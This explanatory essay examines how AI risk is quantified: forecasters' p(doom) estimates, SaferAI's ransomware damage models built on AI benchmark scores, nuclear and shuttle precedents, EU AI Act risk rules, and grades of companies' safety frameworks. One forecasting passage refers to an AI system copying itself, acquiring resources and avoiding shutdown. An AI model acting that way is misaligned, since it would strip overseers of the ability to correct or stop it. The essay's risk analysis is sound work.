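Dempster's rule can also give absurd results. Suppose one engineer is 99% sure that a cyberattack caused a power cut and gives 1% to a faulty switch. Another is 99% sure that a storm caused it and gives 1% to the switch. Dempster's rule makes the switch 100% certain, because it is the only explanation that neither engineer rules out. Yager's rule gives a much more sensible result, with 0.01% belief in the switch and the remaining 99.99% assigned to ignorance.

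Lohn acknowledges that such "strange and varied outcomes" are an important shortcoming. Probabilities have a similar problem, because the result depends on how the analyst combines them. The plain average of 15% and 20% is 17.5%, but Bayes' theorem combines them into 4.2% if the experts' evidence is independent and the starting odds are even. Lohn also concedes that nobody knows whether experts can state belief and plausibility more accurately than probability. Belief and plausibility are probably most useful for questioning a single expert, because the analyst then doesn't need a rule for combining answers.

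### Scoring forecasts without waiting for the outcome

Ordinary forecasting tournaments work poorly for existential risk because feedback on accuracy arrives so slowly, as Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022). Researchers have tried two main ways to get around this delay.

Reciprocal scoring rewards forecasters for predicting one another's forecasts. If the group's median is 0.4%, a participant who predicted 0.5% scores better than one who predicted 5%, whatever happens. This should encourage honest effort if effort brings people closer to the truth and they have no better way to guess what the others will say. Narayanan and Kapoor report that in a test on the effects of Covid-19 policies, reciprocal scoring produced forecasts as good as those from traditional scoring. They doubt that it works for AI extinction, where forecasters have little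 evidence to uncover. Participants in a new tournament could also score well by copying the published medians from the last one.

In the 2022 tournament, the people who best predicted others' views gave lower estimates of every extinction risk. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg et al., 2025) adds that those most worried about AI overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk. They may have reasoned less carefully, or they may have assumed that others agreed with them, as people often do. In a group with a low median, that assumption makes worried people's predictions of others' views less accurate than those of unworried people. Accuracy in predicting others' views is therefore weak evidence that the low estimates are right.

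A prediction about other people's answers is also easy to misreport as the probability of an event. In a 2025 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts to predict what share of their panel would choose each of three descriptions as the best match for AI progress at the end of 2030. The average answer for "rapid" progress was 23%, which the institute first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. But an expert could be certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" without thinking that rapid progress has a 23% chance. After critics pointed this out, the institute corrected its wording.

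The other approach is to look for shorter-term questions whose answers would change people's long-range estimates. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 AI specialists and three superforecasters for *Conditional Trees* and produced 75 such questions. In the 2023 study, one of the best questions was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Participants' own figures implied that the answer would narrow a typical gap between their estimates from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5 on average. This method produces scorable questions, but so far they account for only about a twentieth of the disagreement.

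### More than a ranking of worry?

Some evidence suggests that these probabilities mainly measure how worried people are. Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear war. They may have good reason to doubt that societies handle danger well, but a general tendency to worry would produce the same pattern. In a related survey, members of the public gave a median estimate of 5% for human extinction by 2100 when asked for a percentage. When they were asked for odds and given examples of very unlikely events, the median was about a million times lower. Experts who had already thought about the question were probably less affected by how it was asked, though the researchers hadn't tested this.

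Readers also turn the numbers back into vague feelings. Axios explained that inside an AI company, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while the public takes it as a safety warning. On the same day, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) described the researchers' warnings as a "non-zero chance", which could also describe a probability of one in a billion.

Even so, the numbers contain information that words would lose. Lina Khan, as chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described her outlook as techno-optimistic because her p(doom) was only 15%. One of the sceptics in the 2023 study wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". A reader who saw only "techno-optimistic" and "high risk" would wrongly assume that Khan's figure was the lower one. Asking for numbers and dates also revealed that the two groups in that study largely agreed about the next thousand years,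 which describing one group as worried and the other as unworried would not have shown.

Using the size of the number in a calculation is much harder to justify. If a catastrophe would kill all eight billion people, a measure that removes a tenth of the risk would save about a million expected lives at the sceptics' final estimate of 0.12%, and 160 million at the concerned group's 20%. Both groups could support a cheap measure, and one sceptic saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% and a 25% chance that most of humanity dies. But if the true probability is one in a million, the same measure would save only 800 expected lives. Some superforecasters gave estimates at least that low, and no record of scored forecasts shows that they are wrong.

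## Numerical models of AI-enabled cyberattacks

In December 2025, SaferAI, a French non-profit that works on AI risk management, published a method for estimating the yearly damage from cyberattacks that use AI, along with nine models built with it. The totals are very uncertain, and SaferAI warns against basing decisions on them. But each total comes from an explicit calculation, so a reader who doubts it can find the assumption responsible and change it. Someone who gives a 10% chance of AI catastrophe, a larger and less familiar harm, usually can't show such a calculation.

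### Six steps to a yearly loss

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, divide the work into six steps:

1. Choose a set of attack scenarios, each with one type of attacker, target and technique.
2. Break each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success.
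3. Estimate these quantities for attackers who get no useful help from AI.
4. Choose indicators of what an AI system can do, such as benchmark scores.
5. Ask experts how each quantity would change if attackers had an AI system with a given score.
6. Combine the estimates and their uncertainty into a range for the yearly damage.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine scenarios, from amateurs who redirect invoice payments to a government that steals missile designs. Human experts estimated AI's effect in only one scenario, in which criminal gangs extort money from small and medium-sized companies.

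### Ransomware without AI

Each gang in this scenario has about ten members and $1 million. It breaks into a company of 75 to 250 employees through a flaw in a public-facing web application, copies the company's data and encrypts the originals. It then demands money to unlock the files and keep the copies private.

No register of such gangs exists, so Murray and colleagues estimated their number from about 700 "affiliates", criminals who carry out attacks with ransomware rented from its developers. They assumed that about 200 were gangs of this kind, that 40% of those attacked companies of this size, that 40% of those both stole and encrypted data, and that 29% of those got in through software flaws. That leaves 9.3 gangs, which they rounded to 10, with a range of 1 to 40.

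They estimated 150 attempts a year from a gang's working hours, 350 from past successes, and 400 from the income a gang needs to stay together. They settled on 200, with a range of 75 to 500, because they gave the most weight to the estimate from working hours.

An attempt then has to get through nine stages that can fail:

| Stage | Most likely chance of success | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Get in through the web application | 60% | 25–90% |
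| Run the gang's own code | 50% | 20–90% |
| Gain administrator rights | 70% | 25–90% |
| Map the network | 85% | 70–95% |
| Spread to other machines | 65% | 50–80% |
| Collect valuable data | 90% | 75–95% |
| Keep control from outside | 90% | 80–100% |
| Send the data out | 85% | 70–90% |
| Encrypt the files | 80% | 60–90% |

Each figure assumes that the previous stage succeeded, so they can be multiplied, which gives a 6.4% chance of getting through all nine. A successful attack costs the company about $650,000 in recovery and lost business. About 30% of victims pay a ransom, which averages $550,000, so ransoms add $165,000 per attack. The yearly damage is therefore

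10 gangs × 200 attempts × 6.4% × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million.

An expert reviewed each model's inputs. To test whether one reviewer was paying attention, the team falsified three of twelve probabilities before the review, and the reviewer objected to all three. This suggests the reviewer was careful, but a careful reviewer can still share the team's mistakes.

The published workings also let outsiders look for errors. The 350 attempts, for example, rest on an assumption that each gang *member* carries out three or four successful attacks a year. This assumption is based partly on LockBit, a large ransomware operation that had about three victims a year per affiliate. But the same model treats an affiliate as a whole gang. It implies nearly 13 successful attacks per gang a year, so applying LockBit's rate to gangs would cut the estimated damage to about a quarter. Two convicted LockBit affiliates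 each carried out at least 12 attacks in two or three years, which suggests a figure between those two rates.

Murray and colleagues compared part of their result with real data. The ten gangs in their model collect about $20 million a year in ransoms. If the roughly 3,000 people they believe work as affiliates all earned as much per person, the total would be $600 million, compared with an estimated $813 million in actual ransoms in 2024. The match is fairly good, but it depends on the guess of 3,000 affiliates, and ransoms make up only a fifth of the modelled damage.

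### Turning benchmark scores into probabilities

Murray and colleagues used two benchmarks to estimate what AI adds. They ranked the 40 hacking-competition problems in Cybench by how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. BountyBench uses real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. It has no reliable difficulty ranking, so they had a language model rank the tasks in four ways and combined the results.

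Experts then estimated how likely a gang would be to get into the network using an AI system that could reliably do a given task but nothing harder. Their estimates for several tasks of increasing difficulty form a curve relating benchmark performance to the probability of a break-in.

Real AI systems don't solve tasks in order of difficulty, so the team needed a rule for placing them on the curve. The best BountyBench agent with published results for each task had found five flaws, which the team ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st from the easiest. These ranks add up to 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and including 15 would exceed 113, so the team treated the agent as able to do the 14 easiest tasks. It had actually done two of those and three harder ones, so the experts were judging a hypothetical system with a different mix of abilities.

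The human experts had seen fewer tasks, so the team substituted a nearby one. The paper ranks that task 13th in one passage and 16th in a table. If 16th is correct, the team should have chosen the 3rd task under its rule, and the experts' estimates for current AI may be too high.

Some pairings between benchmarks and inputs are also weak. For example, neither benchmark tests persuasion, so the team used Cybench, which includes cryptography problems, as the indicator for ransom negotiations.

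Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts the team approached agreed to take part. For each input and task, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. They discussed their answers in a workshop run by superforecasters and then revised them. This took eight weeks and cost about $10,000 for one scenario, so the team also gave the questions to Claude Sonnet 4.5. It answered as five invented experts, such as a malware analyst, and one human expert reviewed these answers for implausible values. In the other eight scenarios, the estimates of AI's effect come entirely from these simulated experts.

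### The change attributed to AI

The simulated experts' estimates for the ransomware scenario are below, with 90% ranges in brackets. The last column is for an AI system that can do even the hardest tasks the team selected from both benchmarks.

| Input | Without AI | Best AI of October 2025 | AI that masters both benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 (1–40) | 12 (4–58) | 18 (5–64) |
| Attempts per gang a year | 200 (75–500) | 215 (71–588) | 250 (72–712) |
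| Get in | 60% (25–90%) | 66% (18–93%) | 77% (25–92%) |
| Run code | 50% (20–90%) | 61% (10–92%) | 60% (23–90%) |
| Gain administrator rights | 70% (25–90%) | 76% (18–95%) | 82% (26–95%) |
| Spread | 65% (50–80%) | 70% (45–86%) | 71% (46–89%) |
| Encrypt | 80% (60–90%) | 82% (69–93%) | 84% (69–95%) |
| Victim pays | 30% (15–50%) | 34% (12–63%) | 30% (12–62%) |
| Recovery cost | $650,000 | $700,000 | $760,000 |
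| Ransom, if paid | $550,000 | $630,000 | $630,000 |

The team didn't ask about AI's effect on the other four stages, because their chances of success were already at least 85%.

Most of the changes are small, but they multiply. With the AI of October 2025, the number of gangs rises by a factor of 1.2, attempts by 1.08, the chance of success by 1.6 and the damage per attack by 1.1. Multiplying the most likely values, as in the calculation without AI, gives yearly damage of roughly $250 million, about 2.4 times as much as without AI. With AI that masters both benchmarks, the estimate is roughly $550 million.

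The team's simulation draws each input from its whole range, so its totals differ from the earlier ones. With the AI of October 2025, the most likely yearly damage is $103 million, with a 90% range from $8.8 million to $1.75 billion. With AI that masters both benchmarks, it is $196 million, with a range from $30 million to $2.9 billion. Comparing $103 million with the earlier $102 million does not measure AI's effect, because the earlier figure is a product of most likely inputs, while $103 million is the peak of a very lopsided distribution. The expected loss is the average of that distribution, which lies well above the peak because there is a small chance of enormous damage.

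AI at the October 2025 level increased the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios. Phishing by amateurs had the largest increase, since AI already helped with researching victims and writing personalised emails. No single factor explained all the increases. The expected damage fell in the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts argued that AI tools might mislead or slow down skilled attackers. But Murray and colleagues also found that the simulated experts' ranges were often narrower and more symmetrical than those in the estimates without AI. Cutting off the high end of a range lowers its average, so part of the fall may be an artefact of how the language model expresses uncertainty.

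### Where the estimates disagreed

The largest disagreement was between the human and simulated experts. On the ransomware scenario, the humans in some cases expected an increase in total damage more than ten times as large as the simulated experts did. A few very high human estimates pulled the average above the range of the middle half of the results.

The simulated estimates of probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. The two groups disagreed much more about quantities with no upper limit, such as the number of gangs and the cost of an attack, where the simulated estimates were up to 70% lower. Multiplying the estimates together turns several moderate gaps into a large one.

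The human experts also disagreed with one another most about quantities, and this disagreement grew as the benchmark tasks got harder. Some thought AI would increase the number of gangs by letting new criminals into the business. Others replied that technical skill was not the main barrier, because a newcomer also needs a reputation and sometimes a deposit, which LockBit had set at one bitcoin. One of the most disputed probabilities was the chance that AI that is good at hacking would also help extract a payment.

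Some answers raise doubts about the process. One expert estimated that an input would be a third as large with AI as without it, apparently because they had overlooked the value without AI. Another gave the same answer for every task. The simulated experts sometimes gave lower estimates of the help from a more capable AI system, although their instructions specified that it could do everything the weaker one could. Experts should usually have given wider ranges when their guesses were far from the group's average, but the correlation between distance and width varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another.

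### The reactor study

SaferAI's precedent is the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. Regulators had once argued that physical barriers would contain even the worst accident. By 1966, experts had recognised that a melting core in a large reactor could breach those barriers. Regulators then had to argue that meltdowns were improbable, which required numbers. When the study began, one technical adviser wondered whether they dared attempt it "till we really know how".

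The study's team, led by the MIT engineer Norman Rasmussen, traced how failures of pumps, valves and operators could combine to melt a reactor's core. The team estimated the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. In 1978 a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis supported the general method but judged that the study had greatly understated its uncertainties. The group couldn't tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low. In January 1979 the commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary.

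Two months later, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Operators misread the situation and reduced the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. Regulators had concentrated on the sudden rupture of a large pipe, but the study had found that small leaks, equipment faults and human error contributed more to the risk. The study was right about which causes mattered most, though its total was doubtful. American commercial reactors had run for roughly 500 reactor-years by then, and the study's figure implied only about a 2.5% chance of a meltdown in that time. One accident can't establish the true rate, but this one gave little support to the study's narrow ranges.

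The commission relied on such studies much more after the accident. In 1988 it asked plant owners to look for weaknesses in their plants, and most used the same kind of analysis. It later adopted a benchmark of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year for core damage frequency, the expected rate of accidents that damage a reactor's core. For 100 reactors, that is an average of one such accident a century. Its guidance on proposed plant changes treats an increase in this frequency of less than 1 in a million per reactor-year as very small. The commission still requires backup systems and safety margins regardless of the calculated risk.

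This history is a good reason to publish an imperfect calculation, since critics can correct it and it may identify the main causes before anyone trusts the total. It is weaker evidence that the cyber totals will become reliable, because cyber modellers lack test records like those engineers have for pumps and valves, and attackers change their behaviour to defeat new safeguards.

### The shuttle's 1 in 100,000

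Estimates of the space shuttle's risk are an example of numbers without such a calculation. After *Challenger* broke up in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the presidential commission that investigated, asked how likely a flight was to end in the loss of the vehicle and crew. The answers ranged from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, with the higher probabilities coming from working engineers and the very low ones from managers. Feynman pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for about 300 years and expect to lose only one.

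Feynman could trace a failure rate closer to the engineers' estimate to the record of earlier rockets. About 1 in 25 of nearly 2,900 solid-fuel rockets had failed. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a reasonable rate for mature designs, and that special care could bring it slightly below 1 in 100. NASA officials replied that the shuttle carried people, so the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether they meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

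NASA eventually flew 135 shuttle missions and lost two shuttles. The chance of losing two or more would be about 39% if the risk was 1 in 100 per flight, and less than 1 in a million if it was 1 in 100,000.

The managers' figure looked like a probability, but it seems to have expressed a standard they wanted the shuttle to meet. That made it a mislabelled scale, like an Aaa target that partly reflected how safe Moody's thought Aaa should be. A reader couldn't tell this from the number of zeros, and had to ask which failures someone had counted, or which model had produced the figure, and what evidence would change it. SaferAI's $102 million could be wrong by a factor of ten, but it passes this test because a reader can trace it to the 700 affiliates and the 60% chance of getting in.

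### Four objections to the cyber models

A traceable calculation can still leave out most of the risk. Murray and colleagues chose scenarios partly because similar attacks had been common, so the models don't cover entirely new kinds of attack. Each scenario is narrow, and adding up all nine would not give the total risk from AI-enabled cybercrime. Within each scenario, the models don't account for attack routes that nobody thought of.

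These omissions make the totals too low, but others make them too high, so the results aren't a minimum. For example, the models assume that every attacker has unrestricted access to the AI system. If only a tenth of the gangs had it, the $150 million increase in the ransomware scenario would be about $15 million. Murray and colleagues suggest adding the chance of access as another factor. A developer could then estimate how much a safeguard reduces the damage, which isn't possible with a capability level such as OpenAI's "Critical".

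Attackers and defenders also respond to each other. If AI makes attacks more profitable, more gangs may start carrying them out, and if losses rise, companies will spend more on defence. The models hold defences constant, on the grounds that attackers will probably adopt AI faster than defenders. That may be true for a year or two, but it is less plausible for the powerful future AI in the last column of the table.

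The models mostly treat the number of gangs, attempts per gang, chance of success and damage as independent. Suppose half the gangs are skilled and make 300 attempts a year with a 10% chance of success, while the rest make 100 attempts with a 2.8% chance. The averages are still 200 attempts and 6.4%, and multiplying them gives 12.8 successes per gang, but the true average is 16.4, which is 28% higher. If the skilled gangs instead made 100 attempts each and the others made 300, the average would be 9.2. The simulation partly allows for such links by drawing all the inputs in each run from the same expert, so an expert's general pessimism affects every input in that run. Murray and colleagues decided against modelling the links fully, and the team has since argued that doing so would require experts to estimate even more numbers.

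In a public discussion of the models, one critic suggested asking experts directly for the yearly damage, since they could account for new defences and changing incentives. The critic also warned that experts may agree on narrow questions but disagree with the model that combines the answers. The team replied that experts find narrow questions easier, and that a single broad question might lead each expert to imagine a different scenario. Older research on expert judgement supports breaking questions up, but nobody has tested this for AI. Asking both kinds of question would be best, because a large gap between the direct answer and the calculated one would suggest that the model had left something out. The team would like to do this but has lacked the time and money.

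The lack of data is the hardest objection to answer. Gangs don't publish their failures, and victims often hide successful attacks. Analysts can use security sensors to test, within 30 days, the estimated probability that a software flaw will be exploited, but SaferAI has not yet validated its models against real incidents. Its ranges describe uncertainty about average yearly damage, so they don't show how bad a single exceptional year could be. Murray and colleagues propose publishing predictions before experiments that compare attackers with and without AI. They also note that one of their ransomware models predicts a substantial rise in attacks per gang once AI masters BountyBench. Security companies would notice a rise that large, so readers will have good reason to distrust the model if it doesn't appear.

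### From cyberattacks to other AI risks

The methodology paper presents the approach as applicable to cyberattacks, biological weapons, manipulation and loss of control. The team later wrote that for loss of control it was pursuing "a very different approach that is more qualitative in nature". This seems sensible, because in the ransomware model the team could start from known gangs and typical recovery costs and estimate how AI changes them. Loss of control has no baseline without AI and no record of past cases, so nearly all the inputs to the same equations would be guesses.

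Others have tried to adapt probabilistic risk assessment, which is used for reactors, to AI in general. Murray and colleagues describe a 2025 proposal by Wisakanto and colleagues that covers many more hazards but uses coarser estimates. It multiplies the chance that a dangerous capability exists, the chance that someone misuses it if it exists, and the chance that the misuse causes harm. Assessors choose likelihood bands with defined odds, which the labels in an ordinary risk matrix lack, and combine likelihood with severity in a ten-level matrix. But if assessors know each of the three probabilities only to within a factor of ten, the product can vary by a factor of 1,000. That range may be narrow enough to separate an urgent risk from a negligible one, but it is too wide for setting a budget.

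### How confident should a safety case be?

Some developers write safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. A safety case can include a risk estimate, but readers also need to know how much to trust the argument. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried to express that trust as a probability. They compare it to the confidence we can have in a forecast of sun from a forecaster who is right 95% of the time when predicting sun.

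One part of an argument that an AI system lacks the ability to cause unacceptable cyber harm had seven components, all of which had to hold. Reaching 95% confidence in the conclusion required about 99.3% confidence in each component, because 0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95. With 95% confidence in each, confidence in the conclusion would be only about 70%. An argument with 100 components would require about 99.95% confidence in each, which is hard to justify when some components are predictions about what criminals will do.

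This arithmetic assumes that the components are independent and that the argument fails if any component fails. A developer could reach higher confidence with separate arguments for the same conclusion. If two arguments are independent and each warrants 80% confidence, the chance that both fail is 4%. Shared assumptions would reduce this benefit, as with Anthropic's four lines of evidence.

Barrett and colleagues concluded that numerical confidence is hard to justify but that trying to estimate it can improve the safety case. A reviewer choosing between 90% and 99% for a component of the case must look for reasons it might be false, and the developer can then address the most serious doubts first. They recommend including reviewers from outside the company whose explicit job is to find flaws in the argument.

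## European risk rules and outside grades of AI companies

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. SaferAI's cyber models multiply these two quantities. The Act doesn't specify how to combine them, and Gasiola and colleagues point out that neither the European Commission's impact assessment nor its later guidelines contain a method for calculating risk.

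The EU AI Act bans some uses of AI, sets mandatory requirements for "high-risk" ones and leaves most others alone. It lists sensitive areas where systems normally count as high-risk, but a company that would otherwise have to pay for compliance can exempt many of its systems by judging for itself that they pose no significant risk.

### One tool, three probabilities

Suppose a company sells public offices a tool that checks benefit applications for missing documents. The offices process 2 million applications a year. In 1 of every 20,000, the tool makes a mistake that leads an office to refuse a family who qualified, which costs the family €5,000.

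| Event | Probability | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| The tool causes a wrongful refusal in one application | 0.005% | €0.25 |
| It does so at least once in a year to a family that applies four times | 0.02% | €1 |
| It does so at least once in a year to anyone | Almost 100% | €500,000 |

If a regulator treated any probability above 0.1% as significant, the tool would pass on the first two rows and fail on the third. All three rows are correct, and the Act's definition doesn't determine which one applies because it specifies neither the event nor the time period.

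The yearly total seems the right figure for deciding how much attention a regulator should give the tool, since it reflects about 100 wrongly refused families. But the total grows with the tool's use. If clerks doing the same check made this mistake once in 5,000 applications, they would wrongly refuse 400 families a year, and the tool would be an improvement. A regulator could see this from the error rates per application, but not from the tool's yearly total alone. Gasiola and colleagues sensibly recommend asking for estimates under several interpretations.

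The company also has some freedom in how it estimates the rate. If it tests 10,000 applications, there is a 61% chance that it will find no wrongful refusals, and it could then report a probability of zero. Given the same result, a cautious regulator could instead use the upper end of the 95% confidence range, which is about 3 in 10,000, or 600 families a year.

Severity is even harder to quantify, because the Act covers harm to fundamental rights as well as to health and safety. The Commission wrote in 2021 that it could not quantify effects on these rights, at least in money. Courts sometimes do, as when an EU court ordered the Commission to pay €400 to someone whose personal data it had unlawfully transferred abroad. Several legal scholars prefer to rank harms by severity. This avoids putting a price on free speech, but multiplying a rank by a probability does not give an expected loss.

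Gasiola and colleagues argue that severity mostly comes first under the Act. For example, with some exceptions, it bans police from using live biometric systems to identify people in public places, regardless of how likely each use is to cause harm. Probability comes in later, when a company argues that its system doesn't belong in the high-risk class. This reading fits the text well. A ranking of severity is enough for the first step, but for the second the Commission would have to specify which event the probability refers to and over what period, so that companies can't choose the most flattering ones.

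### What the Code of Practice accepts

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models that could cause harm on a large scale, which it calls systemic risk. Companies can show that they comply by signing a Code of Practice, published in July 2025, and following the safety framework it requires them to write.

The code calls for companies to estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, but the estimate can be quantitative, semi-quantitative or qualitative. Companies can give a range of percentages with a range of damage in euros, a cell in a risk matrix, such as "unlikely" and "high impact", or a single word, such as "moderate".

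Companies normally have to define risk tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable. The tiers must be measurable and based on what a model can do, and at least one must be above the model's current level. Companies also have to justify their tiers and leave a safety margin. They can choose to add other measures, including estimates of risk. OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of cyber harm but defines its tiers by capability, which fits the code.

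This flexibility lets companies avoid inventing numbers where they have little evidence, but it also limits how regulators can use the answers. Suppose five companies each report a "moderate" yearly chance of the same kind of catastrophe, and the risks are independent. If "moderate" means 2%, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is almost 10%. If it means 0.01%, the chance is 0.05%. The code could have required companies to publish a probability range for each word, as the climate panel does for its likelihood terms.

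### How judgements become a percentage

Outsiders also grade the safety frameworks that companies write for regulators and the public. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study for SaferAI, scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each framework got 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100% on each criterion, where 0% means that it doesn't mention the subject and 100% means that it meets the highest possible standard.

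The final percentages are averages of averages. Anthropic got 25% for internal audit and 75% for external audit, so its score for audit was 50%. Audit makes up a fifth of the governance score, which came to 49%. Governance is one of four equally weighted dimensions, along with identifying risks (26%), analysing and evaluating them (21%), and treating them with safeguards (41%). The total is

(26% + 21% + 41% + 49%) ÷ 4 ≈ 34%.

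Anthropic came first and OpenAI second, with 33%. Equal weights are reasonable, but so are other weights. Someone who thinks a company must identify and measure a risk before it can manage it might give the first two dimensions 35% each and the last two 15% each. The table applies those weights to six of the companies.

| Company | Identification | Analysis | Treatment | Governance | Total, equal weights | Total, new weights |
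|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% | 30% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% | 32% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% | 22% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% | 23% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% | 21% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% | 7% |

OpenAI overtakes Anthropic, and Meta overtakes G42, an AI company from the United Arab Emirates. OpenAI takes the lead even with a smaller change in weights, once the first two dimensions count for a little over 28% each instead of 25%. But no choice of weights could put Cohere above OpenAI, because OpenAI scored higher on all four dimensions.

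Anthropic's lead is also small compared with the steps on the scoring scale. Lowering its external audit score from 75% to 50% would take 0.6 points off its total, so two changes of that size would erase the lead. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that reasonable evaluators might disagree about individual scores, and they published their reasons for all 780. The evaluation is good evidence that OpenAI's framework covers more than Cohere's, but it can't show whether OpenAI's is better than Anthropic's.

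The total is an index, so 34% isn't a share of anything outside the scoring system. It reflects what a framework commits a company to do, and the company might do more or less. xAI, for instance, had committed to sharing test results but released Grok 4 without the usual report on them. A company can also score well for having thresholds set too high to catch a dangerous model. The scores also go out of date. Anthropic's score is for its May 2025 framework, which the company replaced in February 2026.

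Scores on individual criteria are often more informative than the total. One criterion is whether a company has stated how much risk it will accept by giving a probability and an amount of harm, both as numbers. Stelling and colleagues give the example of less than a 1% chance of more than $500 million in damage a year. All 12 companies scored 0% on this criterion.

### The AI Safety Index's letter grades

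The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers more than written frameworks. The institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on 37 indicators for nine companies. Seven experts then gave the companies letter grades in six domains, such as governance and information sharing, though not every expert graded every domain. Each expert decided how much weight to give the indicators. The institute converted the grades into numbers, with 4 for an A and 0 for an F, and averaged them.

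These are the results of the July 2026 edition, the latest, with SaferAI's totals for comparison:

| Company | Overall grade | Overall score | Grade for safety framework | Grade for existential safety | SaferAI's score for framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- | D+ | 34% |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | D+ | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | D | 20% |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- | F | 21% |
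| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D- | F | Not scored |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | F | Not scored |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | F | 16% |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F | Not scored |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | Not scored |

Letter grades hide some differences between companies and exaggerate others. OpenAI scored 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01, but both got a C, which starts at 2.0. OpenAI was only 0.02 short of a C+. Alibaba Cloud's overall score is slightly lower than Z.ai's, even though its letter grade is at least as good in all six domains and better in governance, because the letters don't show differences within each grade.

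The order of the top three companies is more robust here than in SaferAI's evaluation. Anthropic's letter grades are at least as good as OpenAI's in every domain, and OpenAI's are at least as good as Google DeepMind's. Anthropic's numerical score is below OpenAI's only in risk assessment, where both have a C+, so OpenAI could rank first only if that domain counted for much more than the others.

SaferAI gave Anthropic's framework 34%, and the institute's panel gave it a B-. At school, 34% would usually be a fail and a B- a decent pass. The panel used SaferAI's indicators and had newer evidence, but the grades probably differ mainly because the two scales have different standards for a good score. Neither grade can be interpreted by the standards of the other scale.

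Changes in grades between editions are also hard to interpret. xAI fell from a D to an F, but it failed to answer the Future of Life Institute's survey for the first time since the first edition. The institute had also added indicators on safety incidents and military use. xAI's practices may have got worse, or it may have disclosed less about them. The institute acknowledges that it often can't distinguish poor transparency from poor practice.

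### A low grade is not a level of danger

Both evaluations mainly measure how well a company manages risk, but the danger also depends on what its models can do and how many people use them. In this hypothetical comparison, "expected yearly loss without safeguards" is the harm the models would cause if the company did nothing to prevent it.

| | Company graded C+ | Company graded F |
|---|---|---|
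| Expected yearly loss without safeguards | $10 billion | $100 million |
| Share that the company's practices prevent | 90% | 10% |
| Expected yearly loss that remains | $1 billion | $90 million |

The company with the better grade is about 11 times as dangerous because its models are much more powerful. A government that inspected only companies with failing grades would miss most of the expected harm. SaferAI's scores of 34% for Anthropic and 8% for Cohere also don't mean that Cohere is four times as dangerous as Anthropic, or that a company scoring 34% has a 66% chance of causing a disaster.

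Journalists can easily mistake grades of companies for grades of their products. A picture caption in The Independent said ChatGPT and Gemini had been rated in the index's December 2025 edition, although the panel had graded the companies that make them. By contrast, eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warned readers that the scores do not certify how safely individual models perform. The index includes some tests of models, but only in the "current harms" domain, which makes up a sixth of the overall score.

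The grades are still useful for judging companies' practices. A customer choosing between two similar products might reasonably prefer the one from the company with better practices, and a low grade for whistleblower protection gives a company something specific to fix.

### Three opinions an auditor can give

Graders mostly work from public documents, while an auditor can ask to see a company's records and test its systems. An auditor can give at least three quite different opinions, so an audit does not necessarily establish that a company is safe.

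| Opinion | What the auditor compares | Needs a risk threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| The company followed its procedure | Records of what staff did, against the written procedure | No |
| The evidence supports a claim | Test results and reasoning, against the claim | No |
| The risk is below a limit | An estimate of the risk, against the limit | Yes |

Suppose a company promises to test its misuse filters every three months and says they stop at least 99% of dangerous requests. An auditor can check the promise from dated test records without judging whether the tests were any good.

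To check the second statement, the auditor might send the filters 1,000 dangerous requests. If 4 get through, the auditor can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 1%, so the evidence supports the claim. If 7 get through, the observed rate is still below 1%, but the true rate could plausibly be as high as 1.3%, so the auditor should say that the evidence is insufficient. METR gave this kind of opinion when it found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support one of its conclusions.

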